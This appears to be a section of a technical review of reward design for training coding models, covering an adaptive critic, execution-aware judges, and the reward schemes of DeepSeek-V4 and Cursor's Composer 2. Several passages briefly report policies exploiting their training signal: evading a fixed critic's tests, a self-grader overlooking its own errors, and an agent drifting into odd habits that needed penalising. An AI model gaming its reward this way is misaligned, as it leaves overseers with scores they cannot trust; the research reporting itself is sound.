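RLAC ran 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for the ordinary test reward. Most of the difference comes from RLAC using fewer problems. It ran about 96 tests per problem instead of 357, but it also had to train and run the critic.

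When the researchers stopped training the critic, the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, as the policy learned to avoid the errors the critic tested for. The share stayed above 39% when they kept training the critic. The policy trained against this updated critic scored 93.3% on HumanEval, compared with 92.1% for the policy trained against the fixed one, a difference of about two problems.

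The other experiment used biographies instead of code and replaced the validator's results with random ones. Training on the random results lowered factual accuracy slightly, from the untrained model's 0.619 to 0.607, whereas training with a working validator raised it to 0.817. Even when a learned critic chooses what to check, training still needs a reliable validator to check it.

### Showing a judge what the program did

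Another way to combine the two is to run the program and give its output to the judge. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 4,700 conversations in which people had compared two models' programs after running them. Fifteen language models predicted each vote as the first program, the second or a tie, once from the code alone and once with execution results, such as error logs and screenshots.

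Accuracy rose by 1.7 to 9.2 points for 13 of the 15 judges. GPT-4o had the largest gain, from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached the highest accuracy, 66.2%. Accuracy fell for the other two judges, from 57.3% to 46.8% for InternVL3-78B and from 55.9% to 48.0% for InternVL3-38B.

Screenshots seem to have caused the problem. Both InternVL models became less accurate on web pages, games and diagrams, where the results are mostly visual, but improved by 4 to 5 points on problem-solving tasks such as algorithms. Developers should therefore check that a judge can use execution output before relying on it.

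Part of the general improvement occurred because the extra output gave the judges the same evidence as the voters, who had seen the programs run. Even with the output, the best judge disagreed with people about a third of the time. The labels record which program people preferred, which isn't always the correct one. Zhuo and colleagues also didn't train a policy with these judges.

This approach could still suit tasks that ordinary tests cover badly. A test can check that a web page loads but can't easily check whether the layout is attractive. A judge given a screenshot at least has the relevant evidence.

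### What developers report using

Developers' reports also describe combining rewards, but mostly by using different rewards for different tasks or qualities. They don't describe adding a reward model's judgment of correctness to a test result, as SWE-RM does. Coding agents are still usually trained on execution feedback. Shum and colleagues list Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 among recent models trained this way.

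*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the two rewards for different tasks. DeepSeek first trains specialist models for different domains with GRPO, then trains the final model to imitate them. Tests or rule-based checkers provide the reward for tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are hard to verify, a generative reward model grades each rollout against a written rubric.

For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, DeepSeek trained a scalar reward model on test results, but it no longer uses scalar reward models in this process. The policy now grades its own answers, and reinforcement learning improves both the grading and the answers. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this makes the scores highly robust and requires few human labels. But a model may overlook the same mistakes when it grades as when it writes.

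Cursor, which makes a code editor, combines several rewards within each task. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent built on Kimi K2.5, an open model. The agent's reward depends on whether its code is correct, how concise it is and whether it follows good engineering practice. Further rewards cover coding style and communication, and the agent loses reward for bad habits such as leaving its own to-do lists unfinished.

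There is also a penalty for effort, which counts tokens, tool calls and turns. Each additional step adds less to the penalty than the one before, so the agent has a strong incentive to finish easy tasks quickly but can still work for a long time on hard ones.

These extra rewards make sense because Cursor wants the agent to handle short requests for large changes. Such requests leave many choices open, and tests for correctness can't settle all of them. In Cursor's internal benchmark, drawn from its engineers' sessions, the median request is 390 characters long and needs 181 changed lines. The descriptions in the public benchmarks Cursor compares it with are about three to eight times as long, and SWE-bench Verified fixes typically change 7 to 10 lines.

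During training, the agent sometimes began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watched for such behaviors and occasionally added rewards to discourage them.

Cursor also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because, when every rollout in a group is equally correct, the division would greatly enlarge the small differences in behaviour that remain. The same reasoning applies to any hybrid reward. SWE-RM's training does divide by the standard deviation, so its hybrid reward can turn small score differences between equally successful patches into large updates.
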